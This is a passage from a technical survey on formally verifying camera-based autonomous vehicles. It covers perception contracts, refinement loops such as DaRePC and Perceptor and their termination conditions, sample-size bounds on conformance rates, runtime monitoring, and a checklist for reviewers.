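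In 2003, Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu showed how to learn $A$ automatically when both components have finite models. If $M_2$ can behave in a way that $A$ forbids, their method tests that behaviour on $M_1$. If the behaviour leads to a violation, the error is real. If not, $A$ was too strict, and the learner loosens it. Because the tool has both models, it can always determine whether a counterexample is real.

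Twenty years later, in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi. They consider it infeasible to prove anything about $M_2$, so they compute $A$ from $M_1$ alone. Their algorithm first confirms that the aircraft is safe with perfect perception, then works backwards from the unsafe states to rule out every sequence of reports that doesn't guarantee safety. The remaining sequences form the weakest assumption, which a perception system satisfies if and only if the whole aircraft model is safe with it.

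For the one-dimensional car at $x = 1$, the weakest assumption permits every report from 0 to 4, which we can calculate without looking at any images. With full glare, the observer's reports in that state range from $-0.4$ to $2.4$. Those from $-0.4$ to 0 are real failures. None fall between $2.4$ and 4, and a perception contract fitted to data would leave out most of that range.

A violation of the weakest assumption is also more informative than a violation of a fitted contract. A fitted contract may exclude a report only because it is unusual, so a report outside the contract may be harmless. But a perception system that can violate the weakest assumption can make the modelled aircraft unsafe.

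Păsăreanu and colleagues also let the assumption cover whole sequences of reports, so it can permit one bad report but forbid two in a row. A contract on single pairs of state and report can't express this.

One proposed use of the assumption is to monitor the network during operation. The aircraft doesn't know its true position, so the monitor can use only the network's reports. This makes the assumption stricter than one that also refers to the true state, because a sequence of reports counts as safe only if it is safe for every true state that could go with it. The method offers no way to narrow the claim if the monitor raises too many alarms. It describes what the aircraft needs from perception, but the developers still have to find out when their network provides it.

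### Loosening as well as tightening

Two software-verification papers from 2026 handle the conflict between conformance and correctness more explicitly than the perception loops do. Both use language models to propose contracts for program functions and a model checker to test them.

*CONVER* (Pirzada, Wang et al., 2026) runs two checks in each round. One replaces every function with its contract and tests the whole program. The other tests each function's code against its own contract, which is the counterpart of conformance. The language model has to strengthen the contracts if the program check fails and relax them if a function check fails. After up to five rounds in the style of CEGAR, the tool switches to CEGIS and records which states a contract must include and which it must exclude. It succeeded on 82 to 96 per cent of 45 simple C programs, depending on the language model.

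Perceptor only tightens its contract, and the loop of Ghosh and colleagues only adds to theirs. A perception loop could do both if, after each tightening, it tested the contract on fresh images and loosened it wherever a report fell outside. If the correctness check then rejects a report that the contract must include because it came from a test image, the engineer has found a real counterexample and can stop adjusting the contract. ConVer similarly looks for counterexamples that contradict its record of states that a contract must include. Unlike ConVer, the perception loop would still lack a tool that can check the component's own code against its contract.

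*Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the temptation to remove an inconvenient counterexample, using a function that reads four bytes from memory without checking that four bytes are available. The first contract requires only that the memory address is not null. The checker finds a failure with a shorter block of memory, and a language model proposes requiring four readable bytes. This change is legitimate if all callers (the parts of the program that use the function) already provide them, but it hides a bug if any caller doesn't.

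Sun and colleagues point out that the checker can't tell these cases apart, because a counterexample disappears in both. They therefore define an admissible refinement, which must meet four conditions:

- it excludes the counterexample in question;
- it still leaves some permitted behaviour;
- it removes no other counterexample unless separate checks have classified that one as spurious;
- it excludes nothing that a known caller or the real code of a called function can produce.

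They prove that an admissible refinement keeps every counterexample that the known callers and the real code can produce together. Their tool approximates the admissibility rule by using a solver to check whether any known caller could violate the proposed condition. In an analysis of 600 operating-system functions, the tool rejected 95 tightenings over 611 refinement iterations.

For a perception contract, the claimed environments take the place of the callers. A tightening is admissible only if no claimed environment produces any of the reports it removes. Repair (c) of the one-dimensional example fails this test. Perceptor's contracts for the unsafe regions also fail it if they are read as descriptions of the present network. A guard for perception could run the observer on many images and reject a tightening as soon as one report falls in the removed part. It could not approve a tightening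 with the same confidence, because the environments are not code that a solver can search.

Sun and colleagues also faced impossible runs. Their tool first checks each step in a chain of calls separately, which shows that every step is possible but not that one execution can perform them all. It then writes and runs a program that goes through the whole chain. On a sample of 47 functions, the full tool found 11 confirmed bugs, compared with 7 without this last stage. In a perception loop, the equivalent is to replay the whole counterexample in the simulator with one fixed environment, which would expose the impossible switch from light A to light B.

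Their guarantee covers only the callers included in the tool's analysis. A function open to outside programs may receive inputs that no known caller would send. Perception contracts have the same weakness if the list of environments omits a relevant factor. TaxiNet's errors on clear afternoons came from the aircraft's own shadow. A contract tightened on images without shadows could have passed every test against the listed environments and still excluded outputs the network produces on an ordinary sunny day.

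## When the loop terminates

A refinement loop can end with a proof or a counterexample, or it can keep making smaller and smaller changes without reaching either. For DaRePC, Li and colleagues proved a completeness theorem that gives conditions under which the loop always ends with a proof or a counterexample. DaReLPC needs a stronger assumption, and Astorga and colleagues give no such theorem for Perceptor.

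### The completeness theorem

Li and colleagues prove that DaRePC stops after finitely many rounds if the observer conforms to the fitted contracts, these contracts converge to the observer as the environments shrink, the computed reachable sets converge to a single run, and the system meets or violates its requirement with some margin. DaRePC then returns either a contract that passes the check for all the initial states or a subset of the initial states from which the real system violates the requirement. In both cases the remaining environments include the nominal one. The theorem doesn't give an upper bound on the number of rounds.

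The proof follows the real run from one starting state in the nominal environment. As DaRePC splits the set of starting states and shrinks the set of environments, the piece around that state narrows to a point and the environments converge to the nominal one. The contract then converges to the observer's nominal reports, so for any distance $\varepsilon$, every computed reachable set is within $\varepsilon$ of the run after enough rounds.

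- If the nominal run stays inside $R$ with a margin, the computed sets eventually fit inside $R$ too, and DaRePC accepts the piece.
- If the nominal run leaves $R$ by a margin, the whole computed set at that time eventually lies outside $R$, and DaRePC reports a counterexample.
- A reported counterexample is genuine because, by conformance, the real run lies inside the computed set.

The published proof does not explain why finitely many splits are enough for all starting states at once, but the gap is easy to fill. If the loop never terminated, it would produce an infinite sequence of failing pieces, each inside the one before. If the pieces are closed boxes, the sequence shrinks to a single starting state. When that state's nominal run is safe with a margin, small enough pieces around it must pass, so the loop must terminate.

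The order of the queue matters when some starting states are safe and others are not. There is usually a state between them whose nominal run only just touches the limit, and the pieces around it may never pass or fail outright. DaRePC takes the oldest piece first, so it still reaches the pieces that fail outright. A version that always took the newest piece could keep splitting pieces around the borderline state forever.

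### What each assumption requires

The loop would stop even without conformance, because the convergence argument does not depend on it. But the result applies to the real system only if conformance holds. Because DaRePC's contracts cover only a chosen share of the reports, a reported counterexample could be false.

The contracts converge when, in every state $x$, the permitted set shrinks toward the single report $o(x, e_d)$, where $e_d$ is the nominal environment. The one-dimensional car does not satisfy this condition. Even without glare, its observer can be wrong by up to 0.2 metres in either direction, depending on features of the scene that $e$ leaves out, so the contracts shrink toward a band 0.4 metres wide. The racing drone's particle filter also fits this condition poorly, since its estimates depend on both earlier images and the current state. The regression can also prevent convergence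 if it fits a straight line but the observer's nominal bias follows a curve, because the permitted set's radius then has to cover the difference however few environments remain.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The original one-dimensional car passes its check once the glare is at most 0.5, long before the limit of the contracts matters.

Li and colleagues note that many reachability tools, especially those based on simulation, satisfy the assumption about reachable sets. The assumption fails for a tool that rounds its bounds outwards to a fixed grid, as in the braking study by Cai and colleagues, because its sets never become smaller than one cell. Such a tool would need a finer grid as the loop proceeds.

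A system meets $R$ robustly if, at every time on every run, some ball around the current state lies inside $R$. It violates $R$ robustly if some nominal run reaches a state with a ball around it that lies entirely outside $R$. The margin is the radius of the ball, and it may differ from one time step to the next. This is harmless over a fixed number of steps, because the smallest of finitely many positive radii is still positive. Over unlimited time, the radii can shrink towards zero, and the theorem then fails.

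### The convergence test

Li and colleagues designed the landing-system test with 80,000 samples to check whether contracts converge. The contracts after 0, 3 and 6 rounds were nested, and the observer's output in the nominal environment lay inside all three.

Contracts whose radius shrinks to zero would behave this way, but so would contracts whose radius levels off well above zero. Six rounds removed only 22 per cent of the samples, so most of the original variety remained, while the theorem depends on what happens much closer to the nominal environment. Plotting the contract's radius against the remaining range of light and sun angle would show more directly whether the radius approaches zero.

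A loop that reuses old samples also runs short of data as it shrinks. With $n$ samples and a permitted failure probability $\delta$, the true conformance rate may be below the measured one by up to

$$\sqrt{\frac{-\ln \delta}{2n}}.$$

At the study's $\delta$ of 0.1 per cent, this gap is 0.66 percentage points for 80,000 samples and 0.74 for the 62,638 left after six rounds. For 1,000 samples it would be 5.9 points. With fewer than 154 samples it exceeds 15 points, so even a contract that covers every sample could not support the study's target of 85 per cent. DaRePC's pseudocode avoids the problem by drawing new samples in every round, but this requires rendering new images.

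### A loop that never ends

A small change to the one-dimensional car produces an endless run. Let the error satisfy $|w| \le 1 + e$, where $e$ is again the strength of the glare. At the edge of the lane, where $x = 1$, the worst next offset is

$$0.5 + 0.5\,(1 + e) = 1 + 0.5e.$$

With no glare this is exactly 1, and the car just stays in its lane. Every positive level of glare fails, however weak.

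| Times the glare range has been halved | Strongest glare left | Worst next offset (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.125 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 1.016 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 1.0005 |

After ten halvings the car leaves its lane by half a millimetre, and the check still fails. Splitting the starting states does not help, because some piece always contains the edge. DaRePC also never reports a counterexample, because the contract always permits the correct report, as it did with the original car.

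This car breaks two of the theorem's assumptions, since its contracts also close in on a band of reports. The missing margin is enough to cause the trouble by itself. Suppose the car starts to the right of the centre and the observer always makes the largest possible error to the left. Each state and level of glare now has exactly one report, and the next offset is

$$x' = 0.5x + 0.5\,(1 + e).$$

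Without glare, a car that starts at the edge stays exactly there. With any glare it leaves, so the loop is still endless.

The same car shows why the theorem needs a single margin that works at all times. The car starts between 0.5 and 0.9 metres from the centre. Without glare, its distance from the edge halves at every step but never reaches zero, so there is a positive margin at every time, as the definition requires. With constant glare $e$, the offset approaches $1 + e$, and the car eventually leaves the lane. A check over unlimited time therefore fails for every positive $e$, and DaRePC runs forever even though the stated conditions hold.

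A check limited to ten steps does end, but only after 14 halvings, which leave glare of at most 0.00006. Moving the lane limit by one centimetre has a larger effect. If the car may go out to 1.01 metres, the check with no step limit passes after seven halvings, with glare up to 0.008. If the car may go only to 0.99 metres, DaRePC returns a counterexample in the first round, because every permitted run is past the limit after six steps.

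### Why DaReLPC needs a stable nominal environment

DaReLPC's loop ends only when the Lyapunov check passes, so it never ends if the system is unstable even in the nominal environment. Li and colleagues therefore prove completeness only for systems that are asymptotically stable in that environment, meaning that they converge to the target set. DaRePC can still terminate when starting states fail in the nominal environment, because it can return them as a counterexample.

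The loop may never terminate even if the system is stable. Stability normally guarantees that some Lyapunov function exists, but the loop tests only the one the engineer supplied. In the landing example, that function cannot decrease when the aircraft flies parallel to its path and a few metres to one side, so the loop never terminates if the region of interest includes that state. The grid can also prevent termination. DaReLPC shrinks the environments but not the cells, so a bound that is too loose because a cell is large stays too loose.

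An engineer can catch all three problems before the loop starts by fitting a contract to samples from the nominal environment alone and running the Lyapunov check on it. If this check fails, shrinking the environments is very unlikely to help, and the engineer should look at the function, the grid or the controller.

### Endless rounds with a solver

In Perceptor's loop, the solver returns an unsafe pair that the current contract permits, and the next contract has to exclude it. In *Abstract Learning Frameworks for Synthesis*, Löding, Madhusudan and Neider (2015) say that each counterexample in such a loop must rule out the current candidate without ruling out any correct one. A learner whose proposals are consistent with all the counterexamples so far then never proposes the same candidate twice.

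Solver errors can break both properties. *Inductive Certificate Synthesis for Control Design* (2018) notes that a numerical solver may return a point that is not a counterexample to the original problem. If the current contract already excludes the returned pair, the pair adds no new constraint, and the learner may propose the same tree again. Perceptor removes these pairs by rechecking them with Z3. If a false counterexample coincides with a safe training report, no tree can satisfy both labels, even though a correct contract may exist.

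When the candidates contain real-valued limits, the loop can run forever even if it never repeats a candidate. In the earlier run on the one-dimensional car, the learner finished because the worst error in the training data (0.3 metres) was well below the worst tolerable error (1 metre). Each cut at least halves the distance to the nearest safe sample, so a first counterexample at 5 metres leads to a correct contract after at most three cuts.

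Now suppose one training report is wrong by exactly 1 metre, an error that is still safe. The first cut permits errors up to 3 metres. The solver might then return a counterexample at 2.9 metres, which moves the cut to 1.95, and another at 1.9, which moves it to 1.45. The cut always stays above 1 metre, so another counterexample always exists. A contract with its limit at exactly 1 metre would be correct, but this learner never reaches it.

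With several variables, a gap between the safe samples and the unsafe reports no longer guarantees that the loop terminates, because the learner can exclude counterexamples one at a time by splitting on the wrong variable.

### Restoring termination

The simplest way to make the loop terminate is to give the learner a finite set of candidates. Löding and colleagues point out that a learner that never proposes the same candidate twice must then either find a correct one or run out. Their example is decision trees over yes-or-no questions, in contrast to trees with numerical limits. Perceptor's development code gets close to this by rounding its inputs to the nearest 1/1024. This would stop the endless sequence in the example above after about a dozen rounds, when the learner could no longer distinguish the counterexample from the safe report.

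A finite set can still be far too large to search. If Perceptor's two-error trees could use only limits between −2 and 2 in steps of 0.01, each question would have 3,208 versions, and a tree with five questions would have about $3 \times 10^{17}$. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) likewise warns that a loop can be slow even when it is certain to terminate. *Are There Good Mistakes?* (2014) shows that loops that receive the smallest counterexamples can solve exactly the same problems as loops that receive arbitrary ones, so getting better counterexamples from the solver is not a general solution.

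Löding and colleagues also show that the loop can terminate with an infinite set of candidates if the learner always proposes the simplest one that fits the data. There must be only finitely many candidates at or below any given level of complexity, so that the learner reaches a correct candidate, if one exists, after finitely many tries. If none exists, the loop can still run forever.

A third way to make the loop terminate is to require a margin. *Counterexample Guided Synthesis of Switched Controllers for Reach-While-Stay Properties* (Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan, 2015) does this in a search for Lyapunov functions whose coefficients lie in a bounded range. Each new candidate must satisfy the condition by a margin at every earlier counterexample, which excludes the failed candidate and a ball of similar ones around it. Because the range is bounded, this can happen only finitely many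 times, so the search ends. However, it can miss a solution that satisfies the condition only barely.

If the search finds nothing, the suggested fix is to halve the margin and start again. This recovers some of the missed solutions, but the outer loop can then run forever unless someone sets a minimum margin.

A loop that is guaranteed to terminate can still need too many counterexamples to be practical. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan's first version did, and it failed on most of the test problems, because successive candidates were nearly identical. They then made the solver look for severe violations first, which rule out more candidates at once. The new version solved at least 17 of 20 problems, each in at most 36 rounds.

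### When to stop

The loop can still terminate with a claim that covers very little beyond the nominal environment. The completeness theorem allows any set of environments that includes the nominal one, so a claim limited to glare below 0.00006 counts as a success, even though no driver or sensor could distinguish that much glare from none.

The most useful precaution is to check the smallest acceptable set of environments first. If that set is $e \le 0.1$ for the borderline car, a single check gives a worst offset of 1.05 metres, which fails, so there is no reason to start the loop. Coarse reachable sets could also cause this failure, so splitting the starting states is worth trying before giving up. If the check passes, the loop can search between this set and the full one, and any result will be usable.

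A minimum size for the claim also limits how many rounds the loop can run. If the claim must cover at least 10 per cent of the glare range, the loop can halve the range three times, which leaves 12.5 per cent. If each round halves two parameters, the loop can run only once, because a second round would leave 6.25 per cent of the combined range. These percentages measure the range of a parameter, but what matters in operation is how often the vehicle meets the remaining conditions. For example, a tenth of the range of light levels might include most flights or hardly any.

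Splitting the set of starting states also needs a limit. Halving the range of each of the landing system's six state variables produces 64 pieces, and doing this five times produces more than a billion.

Coppola and colleagues' loop terminates only in special cases. They set a maximum number of abstract states and raise it when necessary. They also save time by fitting each abstraction to sampled data before calling the solver. If the abstraction cannot meet the accuracy requirement even on the samples, they refine it without attempting a proof. For a perception contract, one could similarly simulate the closed loop with bad reports that the contract permits before computing reachable sets. If any of those runs violates the safety requirement, the contract cannot pass.

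A margin prevents the loop from using up its budget on borderline cases. An engineer might decide in advance to count a worst case less than one centimetre beyond the limit as undecided. The borderline car falls within this margin after six halvings. The log should record "undecided", an exhausted budget and a region that has become too small as separate results, because none of these shows that the system is unsafe.

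The log should also include the worst value from every check, since a trend often appears early. For the borderline car, the first two checks give 1.5 metres at full glare and 1.25 at half. A straight line through them reaches 1 metre only at zero glare, so further halving is pointless. For the original car, the values are 1.2 and 0.9, and the line crosses the limit at a glare of 2/3, which is the exact answer. Real systems are rarely this linear, but two or three values can still suggest whether shrinking the environments is likely to leave a useful claim.

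If counterexamples in a solver-driven loop keep moving closer to the same safe report, the loop may not terminate. That report is at the limit of what the controller can tolerate, and more rounds will not add margin around it. The engineer can relax the invariant, if the safety requirement allows it, or make the controller more tolerant in that state.

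## What a finished run certifies

In DaRePC's successful run on the landing aircraft, 92.4 per cent of the sampled reports fell inside the final contract. This percentage is not the probability that the aircraft is safe. The run also proved a separate statement, but no simple calculation combines that proof with the percentage to give a probability of safety.

### The proof and the measurement

The proof shows that the vehicle meets its safety requirement if every perception report during a run obeys the contract. Li and colleagues state their landing result in this conditional form. The proof depends on the vehicle model, the controller and the reachability tool, and no new camera image can refute it. It does not cover a run in which even one report falls outside the contract.

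The measured result is the conformance rate, the share of sampled reports that obeyed the contract. It depends on the sampling as much as on the observer. The landing contract's rate, for example, rose to 98.6 per cent on simulated approaches. A conformance rate therefore means little unless the author also specifies which states and environments were sampled.

An average conformance rate can also hide a bad environment. If every report from one environment in a hundred broke the contract, the overall rate would fall by only one percentage point. Li and colleagues coloured their map of the kept environments by local conformance rate. The lowest rate on such a map is more informative than the average, because a vehicle may spend a whole approach in one kind of light.

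The guarantees are meaningful only if the sampling distribution stays the same in deployment. Conformance to the contract is a prediction about future images, so it can fail even when the proof hasn't changed.

### How many samples a rate needs

The earlier bound on how far a measured rate can exceed the true one comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any observer as long as the samples are independent. Solved for the number of samples, it becomes

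$$n = \frac{-\ln \delta}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted gap and $\delta$ the risk of exceeding it. For the landing system, Li and colleagues chose a gap of 1 percentage point and a risk of 0.1 per cent. The logarithm of 0.001 is −6.908, and dividing 6.908 by $2 \times 0.01^2$ gives 34,539 after rounding up. They used 40,000, which narrows the gap to 0.93 points. If the assumptions hold, a measured 92.4 per cent then means a true rate of at least about 91.5.

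Halving the gap to half a point quadruples the number of samples to 138,156, while cutting the risk to a tenth of its original level adds only 11,513 samples to the original number.

The formula also requires more samples than necessary for very reliable observers, because it does not account for how rare misses are. If 688 independent samples all satisfy the contract, the true conformance rate is at least 99 per cent with the same 0.1 per cent risk, since $0.99^{688}$ is just under 0.001. An exact binomial calculation gives such a bound for any number of misses and is the better choice when conformance is close to 100 per cent.

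### Fitting and scoring on the same data

Hoeffding's inequality requires the contract to be fixed before sampling. DaRePC's fitting procedure uses the same samples to fit the centre, set the radius and measure conformance, so the inequality does not strictly apply.

In an extreme case, a contract could permit only the reports in its sample. It would score 100 per cent on that sample and close to zero on new data. A ball with a smooth centre and radius can't follow the data so closely, but it still fits its own sample slightly better than a new one.

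Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, calculated the size of this effect for quantile regression, the method that DaRePC uses for the radius. For a linear model with $d$ coefficients, $n$ samples and a target share $\alpha$ above one half, the share of new data covered is roughly

$$\alpha - \left(\alpha - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\frac{d}{n}.$$

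If the landing contract's radius were a quadratic function of the six state variables, it would have 28 coefficients. With a target of 91 per cent and 40,000 samples, the loss of coverage would be negligible, about 0.03 percentage points. With 1,000 coefficients, it would be one percentage point, as large as the margin that Li and colleagues allowed for sampling error. Bai and colleagues derived the formula for normally distributed inputs, so it is only a guide here. In their tests on real data, neural networks fell far short of their target coverage.

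Some bounds do account for the reuse. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, trained a network to predict, from a drone's own state and its estimate of where a landing pad is, a region that contains the pad's true position. Their error bound adds a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{p/N}$ for a network with $p$ parameters and $N$ training samples. But the last two layers of their network alone have 9,868 parameters, and they trained it on 5,000 samples. The penalty then comes to about 17 times a factor that depends on the network and the training settings. Unless that factor is below 1/17, the bound on the error probability exceeds 1 and is useless. The more convincing evidence is their test on new flights, where the predicted region missed the true position only 0.19 per cent of the time. (They describe about 300 measurements per test,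 but a single miss in 300 would already be 0.33 per cent, so the test behind this figure was probably larger.)

Repeated fitting also raises the risk of overestimating conformance. The landing run had 12 refinements and therefore 13 fits. If each fit has a 0.1 per cent risk that its measured conformance exceeds its true conformance by more than a percentage point, the risk that at least one does can be as high as 1.3 per cent. The earlier fits matter as well as the last, because the correctness check decides which contract is last, and a contract that is too tight by luck passes more easily. The drone run had 24 fits at a risk of 1 per cent each, so its total risk can be as high as 24 per cent, which would leave 76 per cent confidence instead of the stated 99.

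Testing the contract on fresh data solves both problems. Once the loop has finished, the engineer freezes the contract, draws 34,539 new samples from the final set of environments and counts how many obey it. The number of earlier fits and the method that produced them no longer matter. If the result is disappointing and the engineer refits the contract, those samples become training data, and testing the next contract requires new ones.

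Splitting the risk equally among the 13 fits is a worse solution, because it takes 47,364 samples per round and still scores each contract on the data used to fit it.

### From single reports to whole runs

A landing takes about a thousand reports, and the proof needs all of them to obey the contract. In the 30 simulated landings, 29,590 of 30,000 reports did. If misses were independent, the chance of a run without any would be

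$$\left(\frac{29{,}590}{30{,}000}\right)^{1000} \approx 10^{-6},$$

or about one in a million. Yet 29 of the 30 runs stayed inside the computed reachable set, as they would have if every report had obeyed the contract.

One likely reason is that misses cluster, because successive images are almost the same. Li and colleagues give only the total of 410 misses, which could all fit into a single run, so between 0 and 29 of the runs could have had no misses.

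The reachable set also leaves room for errors larger than the contract permits. In the one-dimensional example with glare up to 0.5, a car that starts in the centre has a reachable set that grows towards half a metre on either side. The contract permits an error of 0.2 metres in the centre, but once the set has grown, only an error above one metre there would take the car out of the set in one step. At half a metre from the centre, any excess error in the wrong direction takes the car out. A vehicle that follows its path well spends little time near that edge, and some excess errors steer it back towards the path.

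If the vehicle is still inside the reachable set after a miss, the induction in the safety proof can restart from there, so the argument depends on whether a miss takes the vehicle out of the set. Conformance rates do not measure this, but counting the runs that stay inside does. The vehicle stayed inside in 29 of 30 runs, so we can be 95 per cent confident that at least 85 per cent of such runs stay inside. All 30 runs met the safety requirement, which gives a lower bound of 90 per cent at the same confidence level. These bounds are modest, but they apply to whole landings and require no assumption about how misses cluster.

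The contract itself can also apply to whole runs. Suppose the aim is that 95 per cent of 1,000-step runs contain no miss. If we test single reports and add up the risk over all the steps, the miss rate must be at most 1 in 20,000. Showing this with a 0.1 per cent risk of being wrong takes about 138,000 independent samples without a miss, drawn from the states that real runs visit. If we test whole runs instead, 135 runs without a miss are enough. These contain 135,000 images, which is nearly as much data, but images within a run no longer need to be independent.

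The conformal bounds of Geng and colleagues use whole runs in this way and tolerate some large errors in the data. Their 95 per cent coverage is an average over possible sets of calibration runs, so a particular set can give lower coverage. In the earlier example with 19 runs and a 90 per cent bound, the bound has about an 8 per cent chance of covering fewer than 80 per cent of new runs. With 1,500 runs and a single region, the true coverage is usually within about a percentage point of the target. On mountain car, the measured coverage of their regional bounds ranged from 94.7 to 96.1 per cent.

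### Starting states that the loop does not recheck

The proved part also has a gap, because DaRePC's printed pseudocode never rechecks an accepted piece of the starting set after refitting the contract. The earlier result for that piece still holds if each new contract lies inside the old one, but dropping environments does not guarantee this when the contract covers a fixed percentage of reports.

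Suppose the one-dimensional car drives in clear light, at dusk and at night. The loop has already split the lane at the centre and dropped night, and clear light and dusk each supply half of the remaining samples. The contract has to cover 90 per cent of the reports at each offset. The observer is accurate to 0.2 metres, with two exceptions:

- At dusk, when the car is more than half a metre right of centre, most reports place it up to 1.4 metres too far left.
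- In clear light, when the car is more than half a metre left of centre, reflections place it 1.2 metres too far right in 16 per cent of images.

On the left side, the reflections affect 16 per cent of the clear images but only 8 per cent of all images. The contract can leave them out and permit errors of just 0.2 metres, so the left half of the lane passes. The right half fails because of errors at dusk. DaRePC drops dusk and refits the contract, and the right half then passes. The queue is now empty, so the algorithm stops.

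But without dusk, reflections make up 16 per cent of the images on the left, so the new contract has to permit them in order to cover 90 per cent of those images. A car at the left edge, $x = -1$, can then receive the report 0.2 and move to −1.1, outside the lane. The returned contract is wrong for the left half, and so is the safety claim. In clear light, the nominal environment, a real car that starts at the left edge has a 16 per cent chance of leaving the lane in the first step.

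The mistake is possible only because the contract covers a percentage of the reports. If the earlier contract had covered every report, it would have included the reflections, and the left half would have failed at once. An observer that always obeys a contract in a set of environments also obeys it in any smaller set, so each piece could keep the proof it passed with. A rate of 90 per cent might not hold in the smaller set, because the observer may have done well mainly in the environments that were dropped.

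One repair is a full recheck with the final contract, continuing the loop if any piece fails. A cheaper one is to test whether the new contract lies inside the old one. For balls with centres $c$ and radii $r$, this holds in a state exactly when

$$\|c_{\text{new}} - c_{\text{old}}\| + r_{\text{new}} \le r_{\text{old}}.$$

The inequality has to hold in every state that the accepted piece could reach under the old contract. If it does, the old proof still applies.

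The gap may not affect the published case studies. For both the landing aircraft and the drone, Li and colleagues plot reachable sets for the whole starting set under the final contract, and these lie inside the requirement. That amounts to a full recheck. The pseudocode doesn't include one, so anyone who implements the algorithm as printed has to add it.

### Is the vehicle inside the certified region?

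A safety claim limited to certain starting states and environments is useful only if someone can tell when those conditions are met. The successful run for the landing system assumed a speed between 9.99 and 10.01 metres per second at the start of the approach, and a yaw within 0.06 degrees of the runway direction. Few aircraft could measure their speed and yaw that precisely, let alone hold them within those ranges. A usable claim needs starting ranges at least as wide as the errors of the instruments that check them.

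If instruments measure the light level to within 0.05 and the sun angle to within 0.02 radians, the operator has to widen the excluded glare patch by those amounts on every side. The light level is also a simulator setting, so someone has to work out which real light meter reading corresponds to it. The operator will get no warning from these instruments about environmental factors that nobody listed.

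Sun, Yang and Mitra measured the effect of one such factor, the size of the image buffer on their drone's camera, which is a software setting unrelated to light or weather. The main source of error was the delay between the camera and the motion-capture system that tracked the drone's position. They trained with the buffer set to 1 and then raised it step by step without retraining. The share of measurements in which the predicted region missed the landing pad rose from 0.19 per cent to 0.93, 2.05, 4.07 and finally 11.05 per cent, a 58-fold increase.

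#### Working back from the report

During operation, a vehicle has to work with the preimage of a report, the set of true states in which the contract permits that report. Sun, Yang and Mitra used a learned version of the preimage on a real drone. The drone landed only if the predicted region fitted inside a 10 by 10 by 5 centimetre box, and otherwise moved closer to the pad and measured again. It landed safely in all ten trials, while a version of the procedure that relied entirely on the first estimate failed in nine. Computing the region took about 3 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer.

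Miao and colleagues applied preimages to cruise control in the driving simulator CARLA. They combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather were safe with the actual perception software. Their correction module, which acts on the riskiest state in the preimage, made 33 of the other 45 safe.

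The paper proves that the corrected system is always safe if the observer conforms. Non-conforming preimages, the paper's explanation for the 12 remaining failures, are probably only part of the cause. Nine of the failures occurred with one controller and three with another. The third controller, a simple geometric steering rule, had none, although it used the same perception software and the same learned preimage on the same roads.

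The preimage contained the true state for 91.2 per cent of the test data. If misses were independent, a run of only 100 steps would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing none. The successful landings and many of the 33 recovered runs therefore probably contained misses. Some controllers evidently tolerate a miss better than others.

The safety proof also relies on ranking states by risk so that any command that is safe in a riskier state is safe in a less risky one. This works for the gap to the car ahead, since braking hard enough for a short gap is also sufficient for a long one. It can fail for the position in a lane. In the one-dimensional example with full glare, perception can report zero at any offset. A controller that acts on the riskiest state might assume the car is at the right edge and steer half a metre left, which would take a car at the left edge out of its lane. Miao and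 colleagues chose the weights in their risk function by trial and error, so a poor ranking may have contributed to some of the failures.

A separate monitor could estimate the safety margin directly. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) describes monitors that infer distances, speeds and clearances from images and use conformal prediction to put a lower bound on how well the system satisfies its safety conditions. Such a monitor, like the contract, needs calibration data that match the conditions of use. If it shares a camera with the observer, the same glare can cause errors in both.

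#### Monitoring in simulation and on test vehicles

When the true state is available, a monitor can check the contract itself. Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta, in *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems* (2024), did this for InterFuser, an off-the-shelf driving system, on a simulated highway. They hand-wrote separate contracts for perception and control and used a model checker to prove that the contracts rule out front-end crashes, given assumptions about the other cars. The perception contract requires the software to locate other cars to within 2 metres and in the correct lane.

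The 288 simulated drives included 62 crashes. In 58 of these, the perception software violated its contract during the dangerous moments just before the crash. But it violated the contract at some point in 169 drives, at least 107 of which ended without a crash. Sounding an alarm at every violation would therefore produce many false alarms, though the record of violations is valuable for finding faults before they cause harm.

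Three crashes happened although the car had kept all its contracts, which the proof should have made impossible. Goyal and colleagues traced them to how they had defined a crash in the simulator. In these cases, another car had hit the vehicle while changing lanes and dragged it forward. The same check is useful for any finished refinement loop, because a run that leaves the computed reachable set without first violating a contract points to an error outside the observer. Li and colleagues attribute the one landing that left the set to imperfect conformance, which could be checked by looking for an earlier violation in that run's log.

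### A checklist for reviewers

- Check that the safety claim states its condition on the reports, its vehicle model and its time limit.
- Find out where the conformance samples came from, whether they were independent, and how low the rate was in the worst environment.
- Make sure that the final conformance rate comes from data that played no part in fitting or choosing the contract.
- If the rate is per report, ask how many whole runs were free of misses and how many stayed inside the reachable set.
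- Ask for a correctness check of the final contract on every starting state in the claim.
- Look for runs that left the reachable set without an earlier miss.
- Check how the results count images for which the observer returned no estimate.
- Compare the width of the certified region with the accuracy of the instruments that have to recognise it.
- Ask what the vehicle does when it finds itself outside that region.
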